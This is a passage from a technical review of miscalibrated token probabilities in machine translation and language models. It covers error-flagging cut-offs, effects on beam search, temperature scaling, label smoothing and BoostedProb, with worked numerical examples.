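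The tuning data also has to contain enough errors. Marashian and colleagues tuned their cut-offs on 100 sentences per language and measured the F1 score for finding wrong tokens. Using token probability, Aya23 had an average F1 of 0.12 with the tuned cut-offs and 0.13 with the best possible ones, so tuning usually worked well. But on English–Japanese, its F1 was 0.02 with the tuned cut-off and 0.07 with the best possible one. Only about 1% of the English–Japanese tokens were wrong, so the 100 sentences probably contained too few errors to set the cut-off well.

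Even a detector trained to find errors can have a poor default cut-off. Sarti and colleagues tested two sizes of one such detector, XCOMET, on English–Italian translations. With its default labels, 51% to 60% of the tokens it flagged were ones an editor had changed, but it flagged only 26% to 32% of the changed tokens. The researchers recommend choosing the cut-off on text similar to the text the tool will check.

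### Calibration and ranking are different abilities

How well a tuned cut-off detects errors depends on whether wrong words have lower probabilities than right ones. Even a badly calibrated model can separate the two perfectly. Suppose a model gives each of 950 right words a probability of 0.40 and each of 50 wrong words a probability of 0.30. A cut-off of 0.35 flags every wrong word and no right ones, although the model's ECE is 0.585.

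By contrast, Llama3-70B was well calibrated but poor at separating correct outputs from errors when its confidence came from normalized entropy. In tests by Marashian and colleagues, its average expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.05, but its AUROC was 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. Its F1 score for finding errors was 0.13, compared with 0.06 for random labels.

Token probabilities identify errors only slightly better than random flagging does. Sarti and colleagues measured average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged tokens that are wrong, averaged over all cut-offs. For Aya23's translations, flagging the least probable tokens scored 0.08, compared with 0.05 for flagging at random. An editor would therefore see about eleven false alarms for every real error. Recalibrating all tokens with the same increasing function wouldn't help, because it would leave them in the same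 order.

A better ranking requires more information than the probability contains. Lu and colleagues trained a translation model that could ask for hints. A small added network outputs a number c between 0 and 1, and training mixes the model's prediction p with the correct answer y:

$$p' = c\,p + (1-c)\,y$$

A smaller c gives the model more help but increases the penalty, −log c, so the model learns to lower c mainly when its prediction would otherwise be wrong. During translation, c serves as the model's confidence. On 250 labelled Chinese–English sentences, using c this way raised AUROC from 72.6% to 85.9%.

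Lu and colleagues also report that the equal error rate fell from 32.3% to 20.4%. This is the error rate at the cut-off where the share of wrong words missed equals the share of right words flagged. In a text with 950 right words and 50 wrong ones, this drop would mean about 10 missed errors instead of 16, and 194 false alarms instead of 307. These results show better ranking, but not whether c matches the share of words that are correct.

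### What false alarms do to editors

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested highlights on professional translators, 12 working into Italian and 12 into Dutch. For one set of highlights, the researchers measured the translation model's uncertainty by running it ten times with random parts switched off, then highlighted the words whose log-probabilities varied most between runs. The results show how editors react to imperfect flags, although flagging words this way differs from flagging those with low probabilities.

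Some translators edited without seeing highlights, and their edits served as a check on which words needed changing. Of the text the uncertainty method would have highlighted, they changed only 11% in Italian and 22% in Dutch, so by this standard most highlights would have been false alarms. The highlights would also have missed most of the edits, covering 37% of the changed text in Italian and 31% in Dutch.

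Some translators who worked with highlights found them distracting because they often marked text that was fine. Others ignored the highlights and checked every sentence because they noticed that some errors weren't marked. False alarms may also have prompted needless changes. Italian translators with highlights edited more than twice as much text as those without, but Dutch translators with highlights edited about a third less. Each group had only three translators per language, so personal habits may explain part of these differences.

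The highlights did help with serious mistakes. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed negations and altered numbers, and the uncertainty method highlighted all of them. Translators with highlights of any kind corrected 16% to 20% more of the planted errors than those without. Yet most said the highlights hadn't helped them catch errors they would have missed. Even highlights based on what three earlier editors had changed didn't impress them much, so more accurate highlights may not be enough to make the tool popular.

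### How miscalibration changes the winner in beam search

Beam search is still common practice in translation, including with large language models, according to *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026). Beam search compares products of token probabilities, so miscalibration can change which translation it selects even if the ranking of tokens at each step stays the same.

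In the example from Kumar and Sarawagi, "It's ok" scores 0.4 × 0.91 = 0.364 and narrowly beats the correct "That's awesome", which scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Calibrating the first-word probabilities would reverse the result, although "That's" is the more likely first word both before and after calibration.

The correct translation wins as long as "That's" has a probability above 0.91/1.51, or about 0.603. The model could under-estimate that word by 9 percentage points without changing the result, but not by 10. Miscalibration matters most when candidates have similar probabilities, and a wider beam adds more candidates.

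A uniform error, which a tuned cut-off would remove, can also affect beam search. If a model gives every token 90% of the probability it should, a five-token translation gets 59% of its correct probability and a 20-token translation gets only 12%. This under-estimation favors short translations. Many decoders compensate by dividing the log-probability by the length or adding a bonus for longer output.

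Over-estimation can be a problem even when a model's errors average out to zero, because choosing the highest score tends to pick candidates whose scores are too high. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, analyze one correct candidate competing with n − 1 wrong ones. Every score contains independent random noise with standard deviation σ, and the correct candidate is better by Δ. The best score among the wrong candidates is then too high by about

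$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$$

By their estimate, adding candidates is safe until the pool reaches 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²), which is about 8 candidates if Δ is twice the noise σ and about 91 if it is three times σ.

They tested this on reasoning steps with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the models' own probabilities chose the steps, widening the beam from 1 to 4 left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered the others' by 5.4 and 3.9 percentage points. When a separately trained scorer chose the steps, accuracy rose by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The losses are uncertain, since the larger is only about 1.5 times its standard error, but the advantage of the separately trained scorer is clear.

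The same reasoning suggests that ECE is a poor measure of how miscalibration affects beam search. Over-estimates and under-estimates in the same bin cancel in ECE, but beam search will still tend to choose translations that contain the over-estimated tokens.

### BLEU at beam sizes of 10 and 100

Wang and colleagues compared nine English–German models by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The larger models in the table all used ordinary label smoothing and dropout.

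| Model | Beam 10 | Beam 100 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing, no dropout | 23.03 | 22.90 | −0.13 |
| Smoothing only | 24.51 | 24.58 | +0.07 |
| Dropout only | 27.52 | 26.93 | −0.59 |
| Smoothing and dropout | 27.65 | 27.68 | +0.03 |
| Graduated smoothing and dropout | 27.76 | 28.07 | +0.31 |
| Deeper encoder and decoder | 28.86 | 28.64 | −0.22 |
| Deeper encoder only | 29.09 | 29.29 | +0.20 |
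| Wider encoder and decoder | 28.66 | 28.42 | −0.24 |
| Wider encoder only | 28.97 | 29.09 | +0.12 |

Label smoothing prevented the loss at the larger beam, and Wang and colleagues conclude that reducing miscalibration helps when the search is wide. The results mostly fit this conclusion. The four models with an ECE below 14.9 points at beam 10 all gained, and the three above 16 points all lost. The remaining two both had an ECE of 14.99, but one gained 0.07 and the other lost 0.22. The worst-calibrated model lost only 0.13, so the size of the loss doesn't follow ECE closely. Most of these changes are small enough that retraining the models might alter some of them.

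Kumar and Sarawagi tested the idea more directly by recalibrating their six systems without retraining them. They then widened the beam from 10 to 80, or from 4 to 12 for the Transformer. Recalibration reduced the BLEU loss from the wider beam in five of the six systems. The reduction was largest in the Transformer, from 1.2 to 0.4. In the sixth, an eight-layer English–German system, the loss grew from 0.5 to 0.6.

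This is the best evidence that miscalibration contributes to the problem, but it has two weaknesses. Kumar and Sarawagi measured BLEU on the development set, which also supplied some of the data for fitting the correction. Their correction also makes the model less likely to end a sentence before it has covered the source, so part of the benefit may come from preventing short translations. A simpler correction reduced the calibration error of the English–Vietnamese system from 9.8 to 3.8 points, yet BLEU at the usual beam size fell from 26.2 to 26.0.

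### When the most probable translation is a bad one

Wide beams could lower quality even if every probability were correct. Suppose a source sentence has 8,192 equally likely good translations, and faulty data leaves one reference in 1,000 blank. A perfectly calibrated model would give the empty translation a probability of 0.001, about eight times that of any good one. A narrow beam may drop the empty translation at the first step, because many ordinary first words are more probable. A wide beam may keep it and return it as the most probable output.

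Eikema and Aziz argue that searching for the most probable translation at least partly causes problems that others attribute to the models. They cite earlier work showing that the most probable translation is often empty. When they drew 1,000 random samples for each source sentence in their test data, at least one sample was empty for 2.8% to 33.3% of sentences, depending on the language pair. Those sentences had an average of only 1.2 empty samples per 1,000. An empty translation can therefore have a very low probability and still be the most probable one.

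Beam-search translations are also rare among samples. The beam-search output appeared among the 1,000 samples for fewer than half of the test sentences translated between English and German, and for only 4.8% to 8.4% of sentences in the Nepali and Sinhala pairs.

As an alternative, Eikema and Aziz drew 30 random translations and chose the one most similar to the others on average, which is a form of minimum Bayes risk decoding. They scored the results with METEOR, another measure of overlap with a reference. On the Nepali and Sinhala test sets, the average score rose from 24.3 with beam search to 26.0, using the same models and probabilities. For German it fell from 37.1 to 34.4. The alternative was therefore better only where the models were least certain.

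This evidence doesn't rule out miscalibration. A bad translation may rank first because the model gives it too much probability, or because each good translation correctly has a very low probability. Eikema and Aziz also cite a finding that translations from larger beams often start with an unlikely token and continue with nearly certain ones. "It's ok" follows a similar pattern, but the finding doesn't show whether the model over-estimated the probability of the unlikely first token.

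Some losses have more specific causes. Wider beams return more copies of the source sentence in models trained on data that contained such copies. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) found that multilingual models also returned more text in the wrong language as the beam widened, while BLEU fell significantly for German–French and Czech–German.

### Label smoothing can hurt wide beams too

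Label smoothing lowers the probability of likely tokens, which should help short translations compete with longer ones. In an example from *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020), a 20-word translation has a log-probability of about −8.0 without smoothing and the empty translation has −8.94, so the full translation wins. If smoothing cut each token's probability by a tenth, the full translation would fall to about −10.1 and lose, unless the empty one also became less likely. Smoothing made the empty translation win more often in all four translation directions tested.

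*Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) usually found the same effect, although its smoothed models for German and English rarely preferred the empty translation. *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding* (2022) reversed the effect of smoothing on the probabilities at inference. BLEU rose by up to 0.3 points with a beam of 4 and by up to 2.8 points with a beam of 200.

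These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, whose smoothed models held up better at a beam of 100. Smoothing may reduce the over-estimation of wrong translations but also penalize long ones. The net effect would then depend on how the decoder corrects for length, and Wang and colleagues don't report whether theirs did.

Wider beams may affect large language models differently. *Salute the Classic* (2024) tested a language model fine-tuned on 100,000 sentence pairs and found that a wider beam brought its German–English translations closer to the reference wording. Their scores for similarity in meaning barely changed, so a difference in BLEU between beam sizes doesn't necessarily mean one set of translations is better.

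## Can one direction be corrected without worsening the other?

One direction can be corrected without worsening the other, but usually not by adjusting every token in the same way. Lowering all of a model's confidences reduces over-estimation but worsens any under-estimation. A method that treats tokens differently can avoid this if it can identify which tokens are over-estimated and which are under-estimated. There is little direct evidence of success in both directions, because most papers report only ECE or a correlation with quality.

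### One temperature for every token

The most common correction is temperature scaling, which divides every logit (the raw score that goes into the softmax) by a single number T:

$$p_i(T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the distribution flatter, and one below 1 makes it more peaked. Researchers usually choose the temperature that gives the lowest loss on held-out data.

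Suppose a model over-estimates one group of tokens, with a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80, and under-estimates another, with a confidence of 0.35 and an accuracy of 0.50. Each token at 0.95 has five alternatives with a probability of 0.01 each, and each token at 0.35 has thirteen alternatives with a probability of 0.05 each.

| T | Over-estimated group: confidence | Signed gap | Under-estimated group: confidence | Signed gap |
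|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.99 | +0.19 | 0.51 | +0.01 |
| 1 | 0.95 | +0.15 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| 1.5 | 0.81 | +0.01 | 0.22 | −0.28 |

No other value of T does better for both groups. Raising T always lowers the probability of the most probable token at a step, and lowering T raises it, so the probabilities in both groups move in the same direction. Less probable tokens can move the opposite way. For example, a token at 0.35 with a single rival at 0.65 rises to 0.40 at T = 1.5, so raising T can help with some of the unlikely tokens that beam search selects.

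ECE can fall even when under-estimation gets worse. If 900 of 1,000 tokens belong to the over-estimated group, T = 1.5 cuts ECE from 0.15 to about 0.03, but U nearly doubles, from 0.015 to 0.028.

When a model errs in only one direction, a single temperature can be enough to correct it. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate content, found every general-purpose model it tested substantially over-confident. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, without changing the models' decisions or the order of the items by confidence.

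Temperature scaling preserves the ranking of candidates within a step, but when the model chooses from a whole vocabulary, it can change how tokens from different steps rank against each other. At T = 2, a token at 0.60 with forty alternatives at 0.01 each falls to 0.16, while a token at 0.50 with one equally likely alternative stays at 0.50. Scaling can therefore change which words in a finished translation look most doubtful.

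A temperature fitted on one dataset may also not suit another. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that the temperature that works best on validation data typically fails to improve a language model's calibration on data from other domains.

### Mapping confidence to accuracy

The two groups in the example have different confidences, so a function of confidence alone can correct both. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

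$$p'=\sigma\!\left(a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With a = 0.39 and b = 0.24, the curve maps 0.95 to 0.80 and 0.35 to 0.50, which removes both errors. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it fits a step function to the measured accuracies and requires only that the corrected value never falls as confidence rises.

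*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) tested both methods on language models that answer mathematical questions. The methods generally reduced calibration error on data similar to what they were fitted on. How much data they needed and how well they transferred to other data depended on the model and the dataset.

These methods work well for showing users how reliable each word is, but the corrected values no longer form a distribution over the vocabulary. The curve above would raise three candidates from 0.30 to 0.48 each, for a total of 1.43. That may be right if all three are acceptable synonyms, but a decoder that expects probabilities can't use the values directly. A correction based only on confidence also can't distinguish tokens that have the same confidence but different accuracies, such as the end-of-sentence tokens that Kumar and Sarawagi found badly calibrated.

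### A temperature that varies

Kumar and Sarawagi therefore let the temperature depend on more than confidence. At each step, it depends on the entropy of the attention weights, the log-probability of the vocabulary entry, whether that entry is the end-of-sentence token, and how much of the source the model has covered. Coverage is the share of source tokens that have received more than 0.35 total attention so far.

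They first correct the end token. If its log-probability is ℓ and coverage is c, the new value is

$$\ell' = \ell+\log\sigma\bigl(w_1(c-w_2)\bigr)$$

where the method learns w₁ and w₂ from data. With invented values of w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.8, a model that has covered half the source multiplies the end token's probability by 0.05, and one that has covered everything multiplies it by 0.88. The probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1. All other tokens keep their original ℓ at this stage.

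Each vocabulary entry then gets its own temperature:

$$\frac{1}{T}=g(a)\,h(\ell')$$

Here a is the attention entropy, and g and h are small neural networks with three units in each hidden layer. Kumar and Sarawagi trained them on 2,000 examples, half from the training data and half from the development data, without changing the translation model.

For the LSTM systems, g and h produce values between 0 and 1, so every temperature is above 1. For the Transformer, which under-estimated, Kumar and Sarawagi added 1 to each output because this made learning easier, so every temperature is below 1. The expected direction of the error is therefore partly built into the method. But entries at the same step get different temperatures, so an individual token's probability can still move the other way.

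The table gives weighted ECE, in points, under teacher forcing.

| System | Original | One temperature | Variable temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Vietnamese, LSTM | 9.8 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| English–German, GNMT, 4 layers | 4.8 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| English–German, GNMT, 8 layers | 5.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| German–English, GNMT | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| German–English, LSTM | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| English–German, Transformer | 2.9 | 5.4 | 1.7 |

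The variable temperature calibrated the five over-estimating systems hardly better than a single temperature did. It made a large difference only for the Transformer, where a single temperature nearly doubled the error. Kumar and Sarawagi don't explain this increase. The model may have been more accurate on the training sentences in the fitting data than on new ones, so that the fitted temperature made it too confident on the test set.

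The variable temperature changed BLEU by between −0.1 and +0.4 points, while a single temperature lowered it in five of the six systems. For whole sentences, the variable temperature also reduced the average difference between a translation's actual BLEU and the BLEU predicted from the model's own random samples in all five LSTM systems. For English–Vietnamese, the difference fell from 7.3 to 0.9. It stayed at 98.8 for the Transformer, because that model's samples were nearly identical to one another.

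Kumar and Sarawagi's reliability diagrams show less over-estimation in the LSTM systems and less under-estimation in the Transformer after correction. This is good evidence that one method can handle models that err in opposite directions. The evidence that it corrects both errors within one model is weaker, because they don't report separate totals for over-estimation and under-estimation, and they measured ECE only with correct earlier tokens.

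### Learned temperatures in newer models

Later work on language models has had mixed results with setting a separate temperature for each token. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) tested adaptive temperature scaling, a 2024 method in which an added transformer layer predicts a temperature for each position. It compared this method with a single fitted temperature and with a form of Platt scaling that has a multiplier and an offset for every vocabulary entry. The tests used short questions answered by three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

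The single temperature did best. Lamb and colleagues argue that the more flexible methods fit frequent filler words, which carry little of an answer's meaning. However, they measured the calibration of meanings, by sampling several answers to each question, grouping those that meant the same thing, and comparing each group's confidence with its correctness. A method could do badly on this test and still improve the probabilities of individual tokens.

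*Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (2026) shows that a large theoretical benefit from token-specific temperatures can be hard to obtain in practice. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check, and the goal is to make the small model's probabilities match the larger model's. Choosing the ideal temperature for each token would have helped far more than fitting one temperature per task, and even choosing between only 0 and 1 recovered 70% to 76% of the possible gain. But networks trained to predict the right temperature did no better than a single global temperature, and some did slightly worse. The result may not carry over to translation, because the target was another model's distribution rather than correctness.

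*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) proposes learning the temperatures along with the model's parameters during training. Each vocabulary entry has its own multiplier and offset. These could correct a word whose probability the model regularly over-estimates, but they stay the same wherever the word appears.

### Lowering only the suspicious tokens

A correction can also apply to only one direction of error. Huo and colleagues trained a small classifier to find speech-recognition tokens that were probably wrong despite a confidence of at least 0.7. A second small network gives each flagged token a temperature above 1, and all other tokens keep their original probabilities. A flagged token that was the model's first choice therefore cannot gain confidence.

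In heavy noise, ECE fell from 0.086 to 0.036, and the share of tokens that were confident errors fell from 11.1% to 6.6%. Choosing one temperature for each noise level lowered ECE only to 0.082. In the quietest recordings, ECE fell from 0.041 to 0.034.

Only about 30% of the tokens the classifier flagged were confident errors, although it found about 70% of such errors. Lowering confidence in the other flagged tokens isn't necessarily a mistake. If all of them were confident and correct, the flagged group would be 70% accurate, so an average confidence of 0.7 would be right. The training also penalized calibration error over the whole transcript, which discourages lowering confidence too far. Huo and colleagues don't report how much under-estimation remained, but U can't have exceeded the total ECE of 0.036.

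### Graduated label smoothing

Temperature scaling changes a finished model. Wang and colleagues instead changed the training targets. They used a model trained with ordinary label smoothing to estimate the confidence of each token in the training data, then trained a new model with a smoothing weight that depended on it:

| Confidence in the first model | Smoothing weight |
|---|---|
| above 0.7 | 0.3 |
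| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 |
| below 0.3 | 0.0 |

Suppose that in some context translators write "resigned" 80% of the time and "quit" 20% of the time. Ordinary smoothing with a weight of 0.1 lowers the average targets to 0.72 and 0.18. If the first model has learned those values, graduated smoothing uses a weight of 0.3 when the reference is "resigned" and no smoothing when it is "quit". The average targets are then 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and 0.20. (Both calculations ignore the tiny amount each word gets from the even spread over the vocabulary.)

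Graduated smoothing therefore lowers high probabilities much more strongly than ordinary smoothing does, and it does not smooth low ones. This avoids adding to under-estimation at low confidence, but it doesn't raise a low probability above the frequency in the training data.

On English–German, with a beam of 10, ECE fell from 14.26 points to 5.07 and the share of over-estimated tokens fell from 39.7% to 29.1%, but the share of under-estimated tokens rose from 14.1% to 31.6%. According to Wang and colleagues, the method works well for predictions with confidences between 0.4 and 0.8 and less well outside that range, where the original model's over-estimation and under-estimation were concentrated.

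### Did under-estimation really get worse?

The rise may partly reflect the unstated threshold, so the drawback may be smaller than it looks. If the threshold was each model's own ECE, a bin whose confidence was 6 points too low would count as well calibrated in the ordinary model but as under-estimated in the graduated one.

The published figures limit how much the total errors can have changed. If a share s of the tokens lies in under-estimated bins and each of those bins has a gap of at least τ, then U is at least sτ. The same reasoning applies to O and the over-estimated bins, and U and O must add up to ECE. The table applies these limits, assuming τ was each model's ECE.

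| | Ordinary smoothing | Graduated smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (points) | 14.26 | 5.07 |
| O (points) | 5.7 to 12.2 | 1.5 to 3.5 |
| U (points) | 2.0 to 8.6 | 1.6 to 3.6 |

On this assumption, over-estimation certainly fell. Under-estimation could have risen from 2.0 points to at most 3.6, or fallen by several points. The stricter threshold would then explain some or all of the rise in the number of under-estimated tokens.

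If the threshold was the same for both models, the increase is real in that more than twice as many tokens lay in bins whose probabilities were too low by at least that amount. There is also reason to expect smoothing to cause some under-estimation. When only one token is possible, as is often the case at the end of a long word, and the first model gives it a probability near 1, a smoothing weight of 0.3 sets the target at about 0.7, although the token is always right. A model that fully learned these targets would under-estimate its easiest tokens by about 30 percentage points.

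Each model's net gap would settle the question, but Wang and colleagues don't report it.

### Smoothing the other way

Lu and colleagues also varied the smoothing weight but in the opposite direction. Their weight for each token is

$$\epsilon_t=\epsilon_0\,e^{\,1-c_t/\hat c}$$

where $c_t$ is the confidence their hint network assigns to the token, ĉ is the average in the training batch, and $\epsilon_0$ is 0.1. If the average is 0.8, a token at 0.95 gets a weight of 0.083 and a token at 0.3 gets 0.187. Graduated smoothing would give 0.3 and 0.1 to tokens whose probabilities had those values.

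Compared with ordinary smoothing, Lu and colleagues' method raised BLEU by 0.35 points on English–German, 0.50 on German–English, 0.72 on Chinese–English and 0.79 on Romanian–English. They don't report ECE, but the targets alone suggest that their method would leave more over-estimation at high confidence and add under-estimation at low confidence. Graduated smoothing also raised BLEU on English–German, by 0.11 points with a beam of 10. The two methods push confidence in opposite directions and both raised BLEU, so a gain in BLEU is poor evidence that either of them corrected the probabilities.

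### Smoothing toward an earlier version of the model

Lee and colleagues changed both the amount of smoothing and which tokens receive the redistributed probability. Ordinary smoothing spreads this probability evenly over the vocabulary, while their method gives it to tokens that an earlier version of the same model assigned high probability.

1. After each pass through the training data, save a copy of the model.
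2. Use the saved copy with the best BLEU on validation data as a teacher.
3. At each token, compute the entropy H of the current model's distribution and set the weight to α = 1 − H / log V, where V is the size of the vocabulary.
4. Train toward a target that gives weight 1 − α to the reference token and α to the teacher's distribution.

The weight α is high whenever the model is confident. It is also high when two words are equally likely, because normalized entropy is still low. With a vocabulary of 32,000, α is 0.93 in that case, so the target comes mostly from the teacher.

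The tests on German–English talks (IWSLT14) show how much the teacher matters.

| Training method | BLEU | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 35.96 | 12.98 |
| Fixed weight, earlier model as teacher | 36.27 | 13.56 |
| Adaptive weight, even spread over the vocabulary | 37.30 | 18.76 |
| Steadily rising weight, earlier model as teacher | 37.52 | 5.58 |
| Adaptive weight, earlier model as teacher | 37.82 | 1.76 |

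The version with an even spread replaced over-confidence with under-confidence, and its ECE was worse than with no smoothing. Such large weights would be expected to have this effect, since a weight of 0.93 on an even spread would leave the reference token with a target of only 0.07. As the model's distribution flattens in response, its entropy rises and the weight falls, so training settles at a less extreme point. BLEU still rose by 1.34 points, which again shows that better translations can come with worse-calibrated probabilities.

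The results with the teacher are the strongest evidence in translation that removing one error needn't create the other. Lee and colleagues report both the average gap and the largest gap in any of ten bins. On this dataset the largest gap fell from 19.29 points to 3.64, so no bin was off by more than 3.64 points in either direction. On English–Vietnamese it fell from 20.38 to 4.40. The result was weaker on Multi30K, the smallest dataset, where the largest gap was 12.41.

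The German–English model initially only over-estimated, so the method had only one kind of error to remove. The method's effect on a model that starts with both kinds, or on free translation, is unknown.

### Label smoothing in large language models

Label smoothing helps only if there is over-estimation to reduce. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that label smoothing can counteract the damage that instruction tuning does to calibration. The benefit disappears in models with very large vocabularies, where the size of the internal representation sets a lower limit on the entropy of the output and so keeps the model from becoming over-confident. Techniques that push such a model toward over-confidence make smoothing useful again.

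Another approach uses the better-calibrated base model as a guide. One method, which needs no labelled answers, is to choose the temperature that brings the chat model's distributions closest to the base model's. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* found that this can turn over-confidence into significant under-confidence.

The problem comes from questions on which the two models rank different answers first. Suppose the chat model gives answer A a probability of 0.90, while the base model gives it 0.30 and ranks B first. No temperature can make the chat model rank B above A, so the closest match is a much flatter distribution. But the chat model may well be right about A, and the low confidence reflects the disagreement more than the chat model's accuracy. Fitting the temperature only on questions where the models agree avoids the problem.

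*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) accepts that solution but argues that matching the final probabilities is not enough, because further training also changes the computation in the model's intermediate layers.

### Enlarging only the encoder

Controlling model size can avoid adding over-estimation, but it can't remove what is already there. Wang and colleagues enlarged their English–German Transformer in four ways.

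| Model | Parameters | ECE (points) | Over-estimated tokens | Under-estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 88 million | 14.26 | 39.7% | 14.1% |
| Deeper encoder and decoder | 220 million | 14.99 | 40.3% | 14.1% |
| Deeper encoder only | 145 million | 14.28 | 39.6% | 14.1% |
| Wider encoder and decoder | 264 million | 16.09 | 42.3% | 12.6% |
| Wider encoder only | 160 million | 14.83 | 39.7% | 13.6% |

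Deepening only the encoder left all three calibration figures almost unchanged. It improved BLEU slightly more than deepening both the encoder and the decoder did, and it used 75 million fewer parameters. Each row comes from a single language pair, and the differences in ECE are small except for the model that was wider throughout. Most current language models have no separate encoder, so their developers can't use this option.

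### BoostedProb: adding up the alternatives

The methods so far mostly address over-estimation. But Dinh and Niehues developed BoostedProb to address the under-estimation that arises when several words would be acceptable. It works on a model that is already trained and requires only the probabilities from a single pass.

1. Sort the vocabulary by probability, from highest to lowest.
2. Compare each probability with the next one down. A drop is large if it exceeds both 30% of the higher probability and 0.005.
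3. Find the last large drop. The tokens above it form the dominant cluster.
4. If the model's output token is in the cluster, its score is the cluster's total probability. Otherwise its score is its own probability.

The following invented distribution is for the word after "Some animals". The remaining vocabulary entries start at 0.010 and decline gradually.

| Token | Probability | Drop to next | Drop required | Large? |
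|---|---|---|---|---|
| such | 0.360 | 0.060 | 0.108 | no |
| like | 0.300 | 0.060 | 0.090 | no |
| comma | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.072 | yes |
| that | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.006 | no |
| which | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.005 | no |
| including | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.005 | no |

The last large drop comes after the comma, so the cluster has three tokens with a total probability of 0.90. The score is 0.90 if the model writes any of the three, and 0.02 if it writes "that". The minimum drop of 0.005 keeps tiny differences far down the list from counting as the boundary.

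When k correct tokens share the probability, they can't all score high. Adding their probabilities together removes that limit, but BoostedProb never lowers a score, so it can't reduce over-estimation and may add to it. If readers accept all three words, raising the score for "such" from 0.36 to 0.90 is a large improvement. If "such" is right in only 45% of cases like this one, the gap between score and accuracy goes from −0.09 to +0.45. The same would happen under a strict criterion such as TER with a single reference.

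Dinh and Niehues tested BoostedProb in 19 combinations of model, task and language. Its correlation with output quality averaged 0.268, compared with 0.083 for raw probability and 0.208 for the entropy of the distribution. The gains were largest in the ten translation tests, where BoostedProb averaged about 0.40 and raw probability about 0.15. In most of these tests, another model supplied the quality scores.

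The advantage was smaller with human labels on individual words. On the HJQE data, with probabilities from the models that had produced the translations, BoostedProb scored 0.189 and raw probability scored 0.159 on a correlation scale for yes-or-no labels. Nearly all of the difference came from English–Chinese. A detector trained on labelled translations scored 0.239.

BoostedProb did worse than raw probability for very weak speech-translation models. For example, the smallest Whisper model gave moderate probability to the mistranslation "There we have it", and BoostedProb raised the score to very high by adding up the probabilities of the top candidates. Dinh and Niehues recommend having a stronger model score a weak model's output. In speech recognition, where usually only one word is right, BoostedProb made little difference.

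All of these results are correlations, so they show that BoostedProb's scores track quality better, but not whether the scores match accuracy. Testing whether BoostedProb corrects under-estimation would require measuring its calibration error, by comparing its scores with the share of accepted words within each score bin.

### Other scores that allow for several answers

Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, apply a similar idea to whole outputs. They use beam search to collect 100 candidates and compute two scores. One is the ratio of the best candidate's probability to that of a candidate further down the list. The other is the sum of the candidates' squared normalized probabilities, which is high when a few candidates have most of the probability.

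These scores correlated with quality better than earlier methods did on six of nine datasets with one model and on four with the other. Some confident outputs were still wrong, including translations that missed key terms. A ratio can also be far above 1, so it must be converted to a probability before a signed gap can be calculated.

*Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) makes the correction during training, by teaching a translation model to give better translations higher likelihoods. A 13-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed some leading systems at both translating and estimating quality. "Calibrating" again refers to a correlation, here between likelihood and quality, so the method might help choose between translations even if it left every token probability too high or too low.

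### Choosing a remedy from O and U

Choosing a correction starts with measuring O and U on the model's own output, using the criterion of correctness that matters to the user. If U is no larger than noise alone would produce, a single temperature above 1 is the simplest option. If O is negligible, a temperature below 1 may be enough. If the model is strong and most of the under-estimation comes from synonyms, BoostedProb is also worth trying, as long as O is measured again afterwards.

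If over-estimation and under-estimation are both substantial, the reliability diagram shows whether they occur at different confidence levels. If they do, as in Wang and colleagues' models, Platt scaling or isotonic regression can correct both together. That is enough for a tool that displays confidence to an editor. Beam search needs corrected probabilities for all candidates, which requires something like a variable temperature or, if retraining is feasible, a different form of smoothing.

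If a model over-estimates some kinds of token and under-estimates others at the same confidence, the correction has to use the kind of token as an input. Separate totals for names, end-of-sentence tokens and other likely trouble spots can show these errors, which cancel when all tokens are counted together.

After any correction, O and U should be measured again with the same bins, on sentences not used to fit it. Suppose a correction lowers O from 0.06 to 0.02 and raises U from 0.03 to 0.05, so ECE falls from 0.09 to 0.07. If over-estimation is twice as harmful as under-estimation in the intended use, the weighted total falls from 0.15 to 0.09, and the correction is worthwhile. If under-estimation is three times as harmful as over-estimation, the total rises from 0.15 to 0.17, and the correction does more harm than good.
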